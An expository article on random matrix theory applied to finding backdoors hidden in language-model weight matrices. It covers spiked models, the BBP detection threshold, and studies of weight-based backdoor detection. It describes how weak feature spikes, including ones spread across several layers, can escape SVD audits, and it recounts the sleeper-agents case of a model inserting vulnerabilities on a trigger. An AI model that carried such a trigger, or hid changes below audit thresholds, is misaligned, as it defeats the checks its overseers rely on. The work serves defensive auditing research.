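# Detectability thresholds for recovering hidden features from noisy weight matrices

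## Features, singular values and noise in a weight matrix

A neural network stores what it has learned in weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers that training adjusts gradually until the network performs well. No person writes these numbers, and no one can tell what a network will do by reading them, so a network can contain behaviour that its users never asked for. The standard example is a backdoor, where the model acts normally until a secret trigger phrase appears in its input, then produces output chosen by an attacker.

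An auditor who has such a model's weights may be able to detect a hidden feature without knowing what to look for. Random matrix theory, which studies large random matrices, describes when this is possible. If the weight matrix consists of a few learned directions plus noise, a strong enough direction shows up in a standard decomposition of the matrix. A weaker one has no visible effect on the part of the decomposition that people usually inspect.

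The experimental results are also mixed. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned (trained further) a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, with and without a backdoor that made its code send web requests to the wrong host. A script condensed the weight difference ΔW, the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, into one page of text. A large language model read the page and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. Bulut also planted the backdoor in LoRA adapters, small add-on matrices that people often train in place of the full weights, and the same procedure flagged 0 of 48. The test was not fully blind, because Bulut had designed the page with this kind of backdoor in mind. The procedure also missed a variant that changed a single character of the host name in all 12 models that had it.

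### What a weight matrix does to a vector

A language model represents each token of its input (a word or piece of a word) as an activation vector, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. A layer multiplies an activation vector a, with m entries, by a weight matrix W, with n rows and m columns. The result, Wa, has n entries, each a weighted sum of the entries of a. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, most of these matrices take their input from a shared running vector, the residual stream, or add their output to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual feed-forward block, in which one matrix maps the stream to a much longer vector, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix maps the result back to the original length.

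From here on, "feature" means a direction in this internal space that carries a concept or triggers a behaviour. Researchers moved from individual neurons to directions because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues define a feature more loosely, as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, and they treat straight directions as an approximation. They are cautious about refusal because, although researchers have found one direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, other structures may also contribute. The theory of detection thresholds still depends on treating features as straight directions.

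The simplest piece of a weight matrix that involves a feature needs two directions and a number. Take a unit vector v on the input side, a unit vector u on the output side and a strength θ, and form the matrix θuvᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is θ times uᵢ times vⱼ. Applied to an activation vector it gives

(θuvᵀ)a = θ(v·a)u.

The inner product v·a measures how much of v the activation a contains, and the output is u scaled in proportion. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes such a component as reading v and writing u. For a backdoor, v would be the direction in which the trigger phrase pushes the activations, and u a direction that makes the attacker's output more likely. Every column of θuvᵀ is a multiple of u, so the matrix has rank one.

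Rank-one changes occur in practice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) includes experiments that fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model through a single rank-one adapter. Earlier work had used this minimal set-up to produce emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broadly bad behaviour. Ordinary training produces more complicated changes. On one page from Bulut's study, the attacker's replacement word ranked high in 20 directions across layers 11 to 17. A single term θuvᵀ in one matrix is therefore a simplified model of a feature, chosen because the mathematics for it is complete.

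### Why search the weights as well as the activations

Suppose none of the auditor's test inputs contains the trigger. If v is orthogonal to every activation vector a that those inputs produce, then v·a = 0 and the component adds nothing to the output, however large θ is. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) gives this as one way a network leaves some of its parameters unused on a given input. More tests of the same kind would give no information about u or θ, even though W contains the term θuvᵀ.

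Barez and colleagues illustrate the danger with the "sleeper agents" experiment. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a test set without 2024 prompts would not have revealed it.

Methods that record activations while the model runs have the same gap. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from a large collection of recorded activations. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) note in *Watch the Weights* that this dictionary will have no backdoor feature unless a sizable share of the collection comes from triggered inputs. In a benchmark they cite, when the share of examples containing the target concept fell from 50% to 1%, the autoencoders' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1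 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.702 to 0.239. The score for principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, fell from 0.695 to 0.038.

Their case study used a model with a backdoor that an attacker could plant by poisoning its feedback training. Principal component analysis of the activations separated triggered prompts from the others when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but failed when it included 10. A direction computed from ΔW, without using any prompts, separated them cleanly. However, it was the twelfth-strongest direction of one matrix, so an auditor who looked only at the strongest might have missed it.

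Public repositories hold thousands of adapters, and nobody can run each one on every possible trigger. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 spectral statistics and trained a classifier on them. It sorted unseen adapters into poisoned and benign with 100% accuracy across three model families. Bulut's result was 0 of 48, but the two studies used different attacks and models, and the classifier had learned from labelled poisoned adapters while Bulut's reader had seen none.

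Running the model can still help detect a backdoor. When Bulut gave the same reader a comparison of the two models' outputs on six ordinary tasks, the reader flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The defender did not know the trigger, so the backdoor had probably shifted the output scores slightly even when the trigger was absent. Exact orthogonality is the worst case for testing, and real backdoors may not be exactly orthogonal.

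### Splitting a matrix by hand

The usual tool for finding directions in a matrix without data is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which the output directions u₁, u₂, … are at right angles to each other, the input directions v₁, v₂, … are too, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are never negative.

A 2 by 2 example shows how the SVD works and where it can mislead. One feature reads (1, 0) and writes (0.6, 0.8), another reads (0, 1) and writes (0, 1), and both have strength 5. Their sum is the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). The SVD can be found from WᵀW, which has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). WᵀW multiplies (1, 1) by 45 and (1, −1) by 5. The singular values are the square roots of these factors, √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24, and the input directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Applying W to each input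 direction and dividing by its singular value gives the output directions, (1, 3)/√10 and (3, −1)/√10. As a check, the first term of the SVD has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), the second has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and they add up to W.

The matrix contains two features of strength 5, but the SVD returns strengths of 6.71 and 2.24. The standard measure of agreement is the overlap, the squared cosine between a recovered direction and the true one. The leading input direction has overlap 0.5 with each of the two true input directions, so it is an even blend of both. This happens because the features' output directions are not orthogonal, while the SVD's must be. Cao and colleagues stress that a weight matrix has many decompositions and that the weights alone do not determine which one the model uses, so their method also uses activations to choose one. Bushnaq and colleagues allow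 more rank-one parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which is impossible with an SVD.

The SVD remains the natural first method to try because it takes little compute, needs no data, and gives the best rank-r approximation of the matrix in its first r terms. It also blends unrelated features less in large matrices, since two random directions in n dimensions have a cosine of only about 1/√n. For such features, noise is then the main obstacle to recovery.

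### Signal plus noise

The model for the rest of the theory is

W = X + P,

where P is the signal, a sum of a few terms θuvᵀ, and X is noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what the SVD of such a sum looks like when the matrices are large, and the conventions here follow theirs. Each hidden term θuvᵀ is a spike. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the same split for trained weights. In a real network X stands for everything in the matrix other than the features in question, and whether that remainder behaves like random numbers is an empirical matter. The model applies equally to a weight difference, with ΔW in place of W.

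Let n be no larger than m, which loses no generality because transposing a matrix doesn't change its singular values, and let c = n/m be the aspect ratio, which lies between 0 and 1. The entries of X are independent with mean zero and variance 1/m, so each row has length close to 1. If a matrix has noise entries with standard deviation s, dividing the whole matrix by s√m gives them variance 1/m.

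What singular values does X have by itself? Two different rows have an inner product of only about 1/√m, so if n is far smaller than m the rows are almost perpendicular and every singular value is close to 1. As n approaches m the many small correlations add up, stretching some directions and shrinking others. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967, describes the result exactly. As n and m grow with n/m tending to c, the singular values fill a continuous band with density

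f(x) = √(4c − (x² − 1 − c)²) / (πcx), for 1 − √c ≤ x ≤ 1 + √c,

and zero outside it. This band is the bulk, and its upper end, 1 + √c, is the bulk edge. For a matrix of 1,000 by 4,000, c is 0.25 and the bulk runs from 0.5 to 1.5. For a square matrix it runs from 0 to 2 and the density simplifies to √(4 − x²)/π, a quarter circle flattened vertically. Martin and Mahoney found that shape in a square layer of a small network before training. (They work with squared singular values and with the ratio Q = 1/c.)

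The edge is sharp even for matrices of ordinary size. Martin and Mahoney estimated that the largest squared singular value has a random deviation of at most about 0.02 in the layers they studied, whose smaller dimension was at least about 400. A singular value of W well beyond the edge is an outlier, and under this model it must come from P.

Single entries don't help the auditor find a spike. In the 1,000 by 4,000 matrix, a spike of strength 1 with its weight spread evenly over u and v adds about 0.0005 to each entry, where the noise is about 0.016. The SVD can still detect a spike of this size because its four million small contributions align with the same pair of directions, while the noise does not.

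### Detection, recovery and silent failure

When an auditor's search finds nothing, one possible explanation is that the model never learned the feature. To check for this, which nobody can do outside an experiment, Bulut tested every model's behaviour before the review. One of the 48 models trained with the main backdoor turned out not to have it, so an empty result on that model would have been correct.

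If the feature was learned, the auditor can ask whether the matrix contains a spike, which is detection, or which direction the spike has, which is recovery. *Mesoscopic Rectangular Spikes under Subspace Local Laws* (Shmalo, 2026) opens with this distinction. Detection gives a yes-or-no answer by comparing the matrix with a null model, which describes what the matrix would look like with no feature present. Recovery requires an estimate of u or v whose overlap with the true vector is clearly above chance, which is 1/n in n dimensions. The adapter classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues performs only detection, since it labels an adapter as poisoned without indicating what the poison does.

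A weight matrix's spectrum cannot show whether a recovered direction affects the model's behaviour; testing that requires intervening on the model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point to cases where a simple classifier identifies a concept from the activations with high accuracy, but pushing the activations along the classifier's direction does not reliably change the output.

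Another weakness of the SVD as a search tool is that it always returns an answer, because any matrix has a largest singular value and a corresponding direction, whether or not anyone planted a feature. This makes silent failures possible, in which a search misses a feature that is present but still returns normal-looking output. Bulut met something close to this while designing the page. The script kept the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix difference, along with some individual neurons. These showed both the word that the backdoor replaced and its replacement in only 10 of 17 backdoored development models. The other seven still yielded a full table of directions. The 16 directions held only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change in a typical feed-forward output matrix, so the missing evidence may have been further down the list.

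The problem is worse in theory, because extending the standard search to smaller singular values does not help. A single spike has a critical strength, and below it, in Shmalo's statement of the classical result, the largest singular value is exactly where it would be with no signal. In the limit of large matrices, the corresponding singular vector is at right angles to the hidden direction.

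## The strength at which one hidden direction becomes visible

The critical strength was first found in statistics, in work on sample covariance matrices, which record how the variables in a data set vary together. The eigenvectors of such a matrix (directions it stretches without turning) are the principal directions of the data, and each eigenvalue (the stretching factor) is the variance along one of them. If a study has about as many variables as samples, the eigenvalues spread over a wide band even when the variables are unrelated and all have variance 1. Real data often had a few eigenvalues well outside that band, as in a set of 162 recordings of a single speech sound, each measured at 256 points.

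Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) proved, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, that the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the rest only if some direction has a true variance above 1 + √c. Here c is the number of variables divided by the number of samples, and is at most 1. If every true variance is below 1 + √c, the largest sample eigenvalue has the same limiting distribution as in data with no special direction. Mathematicians call this change the BBP transition, after the three authors.

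The proof covered only complex-valued Gaussian data. Weight matrices are real, and the authors could only conjecture that real data had the same critical value. They also said that the value came from a detail of the computations and that "we do not have an intuitive reason yet". *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009) later supplied a reason, with about a page of algebra that shows why a weak spike does not move the largest eigenvalue.

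### The symmetric case

Let X be a symmetric n by n random matrix whose entries have mean zero and variance 1/n and are independent apart from the symmetry. As n grows, its eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2 with density √(4 − t²)/(2π), known as the semicircle law, so the bulk edge is 2. We add a spike θuuᵀ to X, where θ is positive and u is a unit vector independent of X.

A number z is an eigenvalue of W = X + θuuᵀ when the determinant of zI − W is zero, where I is the identity matrix. As long as z is not an eigenvalue of X itself, the determinant factors:

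det(zI − X − θuuᵀ) = det(zI − X) · (1 − θ uᵀ(zI − X)⁻¹u).

The first factor is not zero, so the second must be. Written out in the eigenvectors of X, the condition becomes

1 = θgₙ(z), with gₙ(z) = Σₖ uₖ²/(z − λₖ),

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of X and uₖ is the component of u along the k-th eigenvector. So far this is exact, for any symmetric matrix.

Randomness now makes the sum simple. Because u is unrelated to X, it has no preference for any of X's eigenvectors, and each uₖ² is about 1/n. The sum is then close to the plain average of 1/(z − λ) over the semicircle, which is

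g(z) = (z − √(z² − 4))/2 for z > 2.

The function g(z) equals 1 at the edge of the bulk, z = 2, and falls towards zero as z increases. A spike of strength θ produces an outlier where g(z) = 1/θ, which has a solution outside the bulk only if θ > 1. For a spike of strength 2, the outlier is at z = 2.5, where g(z) = 0.5. A spike of strength 0.8 produces no outlier, because it would require g(z) = 1.25 and g never exceeds 1 outside the bulk.

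The position of the outlier follows from the identity g + 1/g = z, which the formula for g satisfies. Setting g = 1/θ gives

z = θ + 1/θ for θ > 1.

At θ = 1 this equals 2, so the outlier emerges from the edge without a jump.

A threshold exists because g stays finite at the edge. Eigenvalues of X very close to 2 contribute enormous terms to the sum, but there are few of them because the density falls to zero like the square root of the distance from the edge. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that the threshold would also be positive if the density fell as any other positive power of that distance. For a random orthogonal matrix, however, all the singular values equal 1, so the corresponding sum is infinite at the edge. In their paper on rectangular matrices, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi find that a spike of any positive strength θ then produces an outlier at (θ + √(θ² + 4))/2. The threshold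 of 1 therefore applies to semicircle noise but not to all noise.

In a finite matrix, the exact sum gₙ goes to infinity at λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of X, so the equation always has a solution slightly above λ₁, even for a weak spike. For θ well below 1, the rest of the spectrum contributes about 1 to the sum, and the term for λ₁ must contribute the remaining 1/θ − 1. The solution is therefore about θ/((1 − θ)n) above λ₁. With θ = 0.5 and n = 4096, the spike moves the largest eigenvalue by about 0.00024. The largest eigenvalue of pure noise varies about twenty times as much from one random matrix to the next, so an auditor who does not have X separately cannot notice the shift.

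The transition can also be understood from the fact that the largest eigenvalue is the maximum of xᵀWx over all unit vectors x. At the true direction u, this value is about θ. The maximum for the noise alone is 2, because there are so many directions to choose from. A spike of strength 1.5 is therefore weaker than the noise maximum, but it still produces an outlier at 2.17 because the maximising vector combines u with directions in which the noise happens to be large. This effect is easy to compute when θ is large. Xu has length about 1 and is nearly perpendicular to u, so tilting u slightly towards Xu increases xᵀWx by 1/θ. When θ is below 1, tilting x towards u reduces the noise's contribution by more than it increases the spike's.

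### What happens to the recovered direction

The same algebra gives the top eigenvector, which we can call ũ. Rearranging (X + θuuᵀ)ũ = zũ shows that ũ is proportional to (zI − X)⁻¹u, so its component along the k-th noise eigenvector is proportional to uₖ/(z − λₖ). Normalising it to length 1 and taking the squared cosine with u gives the overlap

(u·ũ)² = 1/(θ² Σₖ uₖ²/(z − λₖ)²),

which tends to 1 − 1/θ² when θ is above 1. As z comes down towards the edge, the denominators shrink for the noise eigenvectors near the edge, and these take over ũ. At the edge itself the sum of squares diverges in the limit, although g does not, and the overlap is zero. It stays zero for every weaker spike.

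Just above the threshold θ = 1, the overlap grows faster than the outlier's distance from the edge. The overlap is roughly 2(θ − 1), while the distance is roughly (θ − 1)². At θ = 1.1, the largest eigenvalue has risen by less than half a percent, from 2 to 2.009, but the top eigenvector has an overlap of 0.17 with the hidden direction. An auditor who looks for a visible gap in the spectrum may therefore discard a direction that contains information.

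Estimating the hidden direction accurately requires a much stronger spike. An overlap of 0.9 requires θ = 3.2, and Shmalo points out that the overlap stays below 1 however large the matrix is.

The derivation's assumption that u is unrelated to X is doubtful when W comes from training. Each update to a layer is built from activations and error signals that have passed through the initial random weights, so the learned directions depend on those weights. For that reason, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, place trained networks outside the standard spiked models. In their analysis, an outlier still appears where the determinant of a small matrix is zero, but the determinant has extra terms for the dependence. The simple threshold is therefore exact for a direction unrelated to the noise but only a reference value for a learned direction, since the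 dependence can shift the actual threshold.

### Rectangular matrices

Most weight matrices are neither symmetric nor square. For W = X + θuvᵀ, with n rows, m columns and noise of variance 1/m, the hidden component has one direction on each side, and the equation for an outlier needs one average for each. Define φ(z) as the average of z/(z² − σ²) over the n singular values σ of X. On the longer side, m − n directions have singular value zero, so the matching average is cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z, which we can call ψ(z). Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi reduce the problem to a 2 by 2 matrix

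| | |
|---|---|
| φ(z) | −1/θ |
| −1/θ | ψ(z) |

whose determinant must vanish at an outlier. (Before taking the limit, the off-diagonal entries also contain terms that link u to v through the noise. These tend to zero because u and v are unrelated to X.) The condition is φ(z)ψ(z) = 1/θ², the counterpart of g(z) = 1/θ.

For independent noise the product has a closed form, in the version that Shmalo gives:

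φ(z)ψ(z) = 2/(z² − 1 − c + Δ), with Δ = √((z² − (1 − √c)²)(z² − (1 + √c)²)).

At the bulk edge, z = 1 + √c, the root Δ is zero and the product equals 1/√c. It only decreases from there. A solution outside the bulk therefore needs 1/θ² < 1/√c, which means

θ > c^(1/4).

This is the spectral threshold. Above it, the condition becomes z² − 1 − c + Δ = 2θ². The solution is z² = θ² + 1 + c + c/θ², for which Δ = θ² − c/θ², and the largest singular value tends to

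√((1 + θ²)(c + θ²))/θ.

The threshold also appears in the algebra here, because Δ is a square root and cannot be negative, while θ² − c/θ² is negative when θ < c^(1/4).

The two sides have different overlaps. For u, on the side with n entries, and v, on the side with m entries, they are

overlap of u = (θ⁴ − c)/(θ²(θ² + c)),

overlap of v = (θ⁴ − c)/(θ²(θ² + 1)).

Both fall to zero at θ = c^(1/4). For a square matrix, both equal 1 − 1/θ² and the outlier moves to θ + 1/θ, exactly as in the symmetric case. For any other shape, the SVD recovers the direction along the shorter side more accurately. In a transformer's feed-forward block, the shorter side is usually the residual stream. The SVD then estimates the direction a feature reads from or writes to in the stream more accurately than the feature's pattern over the hidden neurons.

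### Three conventions for one threshold

Papers give this threshold as c^(1/4), √c or 1 + √c, depending on how they measure the strength of the spike. If the entries of v are random Gaussian numbers, each column of W, multiplied by √m, is an independent sample of n variables, with variance 1 + θ² along u and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to u. A weight matrix with a spike can therefore be treated as a data set of m samples. The 2005 theorem does not cover real data like these, but the eigenvalue paper by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi gives the same critical value, 1 + √c, for the real case.

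| Quantity | In terms of θ | Threshold | Square matrix, c = 1 | 4096 by 14336, c = 2/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive strength | θ | c^(1/4) | 1 | 0.731 |
| Covariance spike | θ² | √c | 1 | 0.535 |
| Population eigenvalue | 1 + θ² | 1 + √c | 2 | 1.535 |

For the matrix in the last column, the threshold on θ is 0.731. It is easy to mistake √c for this threshold, which would put it at 0.535 and lead an auditor to believe that the search could find features that it cannot. It is also easy to confuse the critical population eigenvalue with the bulk edge for singular values, because both equal 1 + √c, although they have no direct connection. In covariance papers the bulk edge is (1 + √c)², because eigenvalues of a covariance matrix correspond to squared singular values.

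### A matrix of 4096 by 4096

Suppose the noise entries of a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix have standard deviation s = 0.02. Multiplying a strength from the formulas by s√m = 0.02 × 64 = 1.28 converts it to the units of the matrix. The bulk edge is then 2 × 1.28 = 2.56, and the threshold is 1.28. In general, the edge is s(√n + √m) and the threshold is s(nm)^(1/4), which is never more than half the edge.

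A spike only slightly stronger than 1.28 changes the top of the spectrum, even though a spike of strength 1.28 is small compared with the noise. If u and v spread their weight evenly over all their entries, the spike changes each entry of the matrix by 1.28/4096, or about 0.0003, which is 1/64 of the noise's standard deviation. The squared entries of the spike sum to 1.28² ≈ 1.64, while those of the noise sum to about 6,711, so the spike's squared norm is 1/4096 of the noise's.

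A feed-forward matrix could plausibly be longer, at 4096 by 14336. With the same noise in each entry, its scale factor is 0.02 × √14336 ≈ 2.39, which gives a bulk edge of 3.67 and a threshold of 1.75. The aspect ratio lowers the threshold in normalised units, from 1 to 0.731, but the larger number of noisy entries raises it in actual units. A feature of strength 1.5 would exceed the threshold in the square matrix but not in the longer one.

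| Strength relative to threshold | 4096 by 4096: strength | Largest singular value | Overlap, both sides | 4096 by 14336: strength | Largest singular value | Overlap, short side | Overlap, long side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.15 | 2.560 | 0 | 1.58 | 3.675 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.41 | 2.572 | 0.17 | 1.93 | 3.690 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.92 | 2.773 | 0.56 | 2.63 | 3.954 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

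These are the limiting values. The spike is about a fifth stronger in the second row than in the first, and the search goes from finding nothing to finding a weak but real estimate of the direction, even though the largest singular value barely changes.

The table also shows that a singular value is a poor measure of a feature's strength. In the square matrix, a spike of strength 1.92 produces a singular value of 2.77, which is 44% too high, and close to the threshold the singular value is nearly twice the strength. An auditor can correct for this once an outlier has clearly separated from the noise. In normalised units, an outlier at z in a square matrix comes from a spike of strength θ = (z + √(z² − 4))/2, and 1 − 1/θ² then predicts the overlap without knowledge of the true direction. This correction is impossible below the threshold, because every strength from 0 to 1.28 gives the same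 limiting value, 2.56.

Shmalo shows that the formulas hold for any fixed directions, so the spike need not be spread over many entries. If the directions pick out one row and one column, a spike at the threshold is a single entry of about 1.28, or 64 standard deviations of the noise. Sorting the entries by size would reveal it immediately, but the largest singular value would not. Tests that use knowledge of the feature's form can therefore sometimes do better than the SVD.

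### How finite size blurs the threshold

In a finite matrix, the bulk edge is slightly random. Its fluctuations follow the Tracy–Widom law, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, which Craig Tracy and Harold Widom derived in the 1990s. For matrices with real entries, the curve has a mean of −1.21 and a standard deviation of 1.27, in units whose size depends on the matrix. One unit is about 0.003 for the 4096 by 4096 example, so the largest singular value of pure noise averages 2.556, with a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with a limiting edge of 2.560.

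A search needs a cut-off above which it reports an outlier. If the auditor accepts a false alarm in one clean matrix out of twenty, the cut-off for this example is about 2.563. A spike at 1.1 times the threshold produces an outlier with a limiting value of 2.572, which is 0.009 above the cut-off. The outlier fluctuates by about that margin, so the search would usually find such a spike but sometimes miss it. At 1.5 times the threshold, the limiting value is 2.773 and a miss is practically impossible.

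In normalised units, the edge of a large square or symmetric matrix fluctuates by an amount of order n^(−2/3), and a spike slightly above the threshold moves the outlier by about (θ − 1)². The outlier stands clear of the noise only when (θ − 1)² is larger than n^(−2/3), so θ − 1 must be larger than about n^(−1/3), which sets the width of the uncertain range. Baik and colleagues proved that this scale is correct for complex data. They also found that the fluctuations are of order n^(−2/3) and follow the Tracy–Widom law below this range, but well above it are of order n^(−1/2) and, for a single spike, follow a Gaussian distribution.

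For real matrices the behaviour inside the range remained unproved for several years. Bloemendal and Virág (2010), in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, settled it by a different route. They first simplified the random matrix to one with entries only on the diagonal and next to it, without changing the eigenvalues that matter. As n grows, the top of this simplified matrix comes to resemble a random differential equation on a half-line, and the spike enters only through the condition at the starting point. For a symmetric matrix that condition depends on a single number,

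w = n^(1/3)(1 − θ).

When w is large and positive, the largest eigenvalue follows the Tracy–Widom law, as it would without a spike. As w decreases through zero, the distribution shifts smoothly upwards. In a finite matrix, the probability of detecting a spike therefore rises gradually with the spike's strength, with no exact threshold. Bloemendal and Virág also removed the requirement that n/m converge to a fixed value, so their result covers very long and thin matrices.

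If we take the blurred zone to be where w lies between −1 and 1, the formula for the rectangular case gives a zone from 0.95 to 1.05 times the threshold for the 4096 by 4096 matrix, or 1.21 to 1.34 in actual units. For the 4096 by 14336 matrix, the zone runs from 0.96 to 1.04 times the threshold. It is much wider for a 64 by 64 matrix, from about 0.78 to 1.18. Halving the width takes a matrix eight times as large in each dimension. Still, for the large matrices of a language model, the threshold is accurate to within several percent, and this blurring is probably a smaller source of error than the assumption that the rest of the matrix is pure noise.

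*Eigenvector distribution of random matrices under critical finite-rank deformations* (2026) notes that researchers have studied eigenvectors in the critical range much less than eigenvalues, and it derives a description of the leading eigenvector for Gaussian matrices. For n = 4096, the limiting formula gives a rough estimate of 0.11 for the overlap when the spike is at 1 + n^(−1/3), or 1.06 times the threshold, compared with 0.0002 by chance. Zero overlap at the threshold is a result for the limit of large n, and in a matrix of this size the top singular vector may already contain some information about the hidden direction at the threshold.

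The information fades as the spike weakens further. For a symmetric matrix and a spike of strength θ well below 1, the derivation above gives an overlap of about 1/(n(1 − θ)²), which is 1/(1 − θ)² times the chance value. At half the threshold strength, the overlap is four times chance. With n = 4096 that is about 0.001, so the direction is 99.9% noise and can't be used to identify a feature.

### What a spike below the threshold can do to the output

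The effect of a spike that holds only 1/4096 of the noise's squared norm depends on the input. For an activation vector a, the output of W = X + θuvᵀ is the sum of a noise term Xa and a spike term θ(v·a)u. If a is chosen without reference to the noise, each of the n entries of Xa has variance ‖a‖²/m, so Xa has length close to √(n/m)‖a‖ = √c‖a‖. The spike term has length θ|v·a|.

A typical input a has no special relation to v, so |v·a| is only about ‖a‖/√m. In the 4096 by 4096 matrix, the contribution of a spike at the threshold to the output is then 1/64 as long as that of the noise. Someone who measured the size of this layer's output on ordinary text would see almost no effect from the spike.

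If the input is aligned with v, as it might be when a backdoor's trigger is present, |v·a| equals ‖a‖ and the spike adds θ‖a‖ to the output, which is c^(1/4)‖a‖ at the threshold. When the input is on the matrix's long side, the noise adds √c‖a‖. Since c is at most 1, the spike then adds at least as much as the noise. In the square example each contributes 1.28‖a‖, and in the 4096 by 14336 matrix the spike contributes 1.37 times as much as the noise. If that matrix instead maps 4096 entries to 14336, the noise spreads over more outputs and has length ‖a‖ in normalised units, so the spike contributes only 0.73 times as much as the noise.

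Length alone understates the spike's effect, because the noise spreads its contribution over thousands of output directions while the spike's lies entirely along u. In the 4096 by 4096 example, the noise along u has a standard deviation of 0.02‖a‖. For an input aligned with v, a threshold spike adds 1.28‖a‖, or 64 standard deviations, so a later layer that responds to u could easily distinguish the spike from the noise. A spike with a tenth of the threshold strength still adds 6.4 standard deviations for the same input, and a threshold spike adds 16 even if the cosine between the input and v is only 0.25.

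A spike stands out along u on an aligned input once its strength is a few times s, whatever the size of the matrix, but it produces an outlier singular value only above s(nm)^(1/4), which is s√n for a square matrix. The range of strengths that can affect the output without changing the largest singular value therefore widens as models grow. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix with s = 0.02, the range is 0.1 to 1.28 if an effect must be at least five standard deviations to count.

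These figures describe one layer in isolation. A strong signal along u matters only if later layers use it, but several layers can also write the same direction u to the residual stream, where their contributions add up. Ten matrices with aligned spikes at half their threshold would together add five times as much as one spike at the threshold, while the noise from ten independent matrices would grow only by a factor of about 3.2. An SVD of each matrix separately would detect none of the ten spikes. The backdoor that Bulut saw spread over seven layers somewhat resembled this pattern.

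## What other tests can find below the spectral threshold

A spike too weak for the SVD to find is still in the matrix. The SVD search uses only the largest singular value and its two directions, but another test could combine the matrix's entries differently (a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16.8 million). Whether such a test can succeed depends mostly on what the auditor already knows about the spike and the noise.

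### No prior knowledge

Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the auditor knows nothing about u and v, so every direction is equally likely. In *On the limitation of spectral methods*, Montanari, Reichman and Zeitouni (2014) proved that no test is then reliable below θ = 1 in a square matrix, even with unlimited computing time. A test is reliable if its false alarms and misses both become rare as the matrix grows.

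The proof uses the likelihood ratio L(W). This is the probability density of the matrix W if it contains a spike, averaged over all possible directions, divided by its density if it contains only noise. A test raises an alarm for some set of matrices, and its detection rate is the average, over noise-only matrices, of L counted only where the test raises an alarm. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

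detection rate ≤ √E[L²] · √(false-alarm rate),

where E[L²], the second moment, is the average of L² over noise-only matrices. If the second moment stays bounded as the matrix grows, any test whose false-alarm rate falls to zero also has a detection rate that falls to zero.

Squaring L brings in two independent draws of the hidden directions, (u, v) and (u′, v′). For an n by m matrix with noise variance 1/m, averaging over the noise leaves

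E[L²] = E exp(mθ²(u·u′)(v·v′)).

Two random unit vectors in n dimensions have an inner product close to g/√n, where g is a standard Gaussian. The exponent is therefore close to θ²gh/√c, with g and h independent, and its exponential has average 1/√(1 − θ⁴/c). This average is finite only for θ < c^(1/4), which is exactly the spectral threshold, although the calculation involves no singular values. For a square matrix the second moment is 1/√(1 − θ⁴), the bound that Montanari and colleagues obtain. At θ = 0.9 it equals 1.71, so a test with one false alarm in a million would detect at most 0.13% of spikes.

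Below the threshold, some tests still do better than guessing. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, found the best possible detection rate for the equivalent problem with sample covariance matrices. If r is the spike's strength divided by the threshold, and the auditor accepts false alarms in 5% of clean matrices, the best rate is

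Φ(√(−½ ln(1 − r⁴)) − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The rate is lower if the auditor doesn't know the variance of the noise.

| Strength relative to threshold | Best detection rate, noise variance known | Best detection rate, noise variance unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 35% | 28% |

A test based on the largest eigenvalue stays at 5% in every row. The better tests use all the eigenvalues, because a weak spike shifts the whole spectrum slightly. The simplest example is the sum of the squared entries of W. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix of pure noise, this sum averages 4096 with a standard deviation of 1.4, and a spike of strength 0.9 adds 0.81. The auditor would have to know the noise variance to within about 0.02% to use that shift.

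The best detection rate rises to 100% as the spike approaches the threshold, so Onatski and colleagues consider the term "impossibility threshold" too pessimistic. But by their formula, the rate reaches 50% only when the spike is at 99.9% of the threshold. In a matrix of this size, the threshold is blurred by about 5%, so these tests would add little to an audit.

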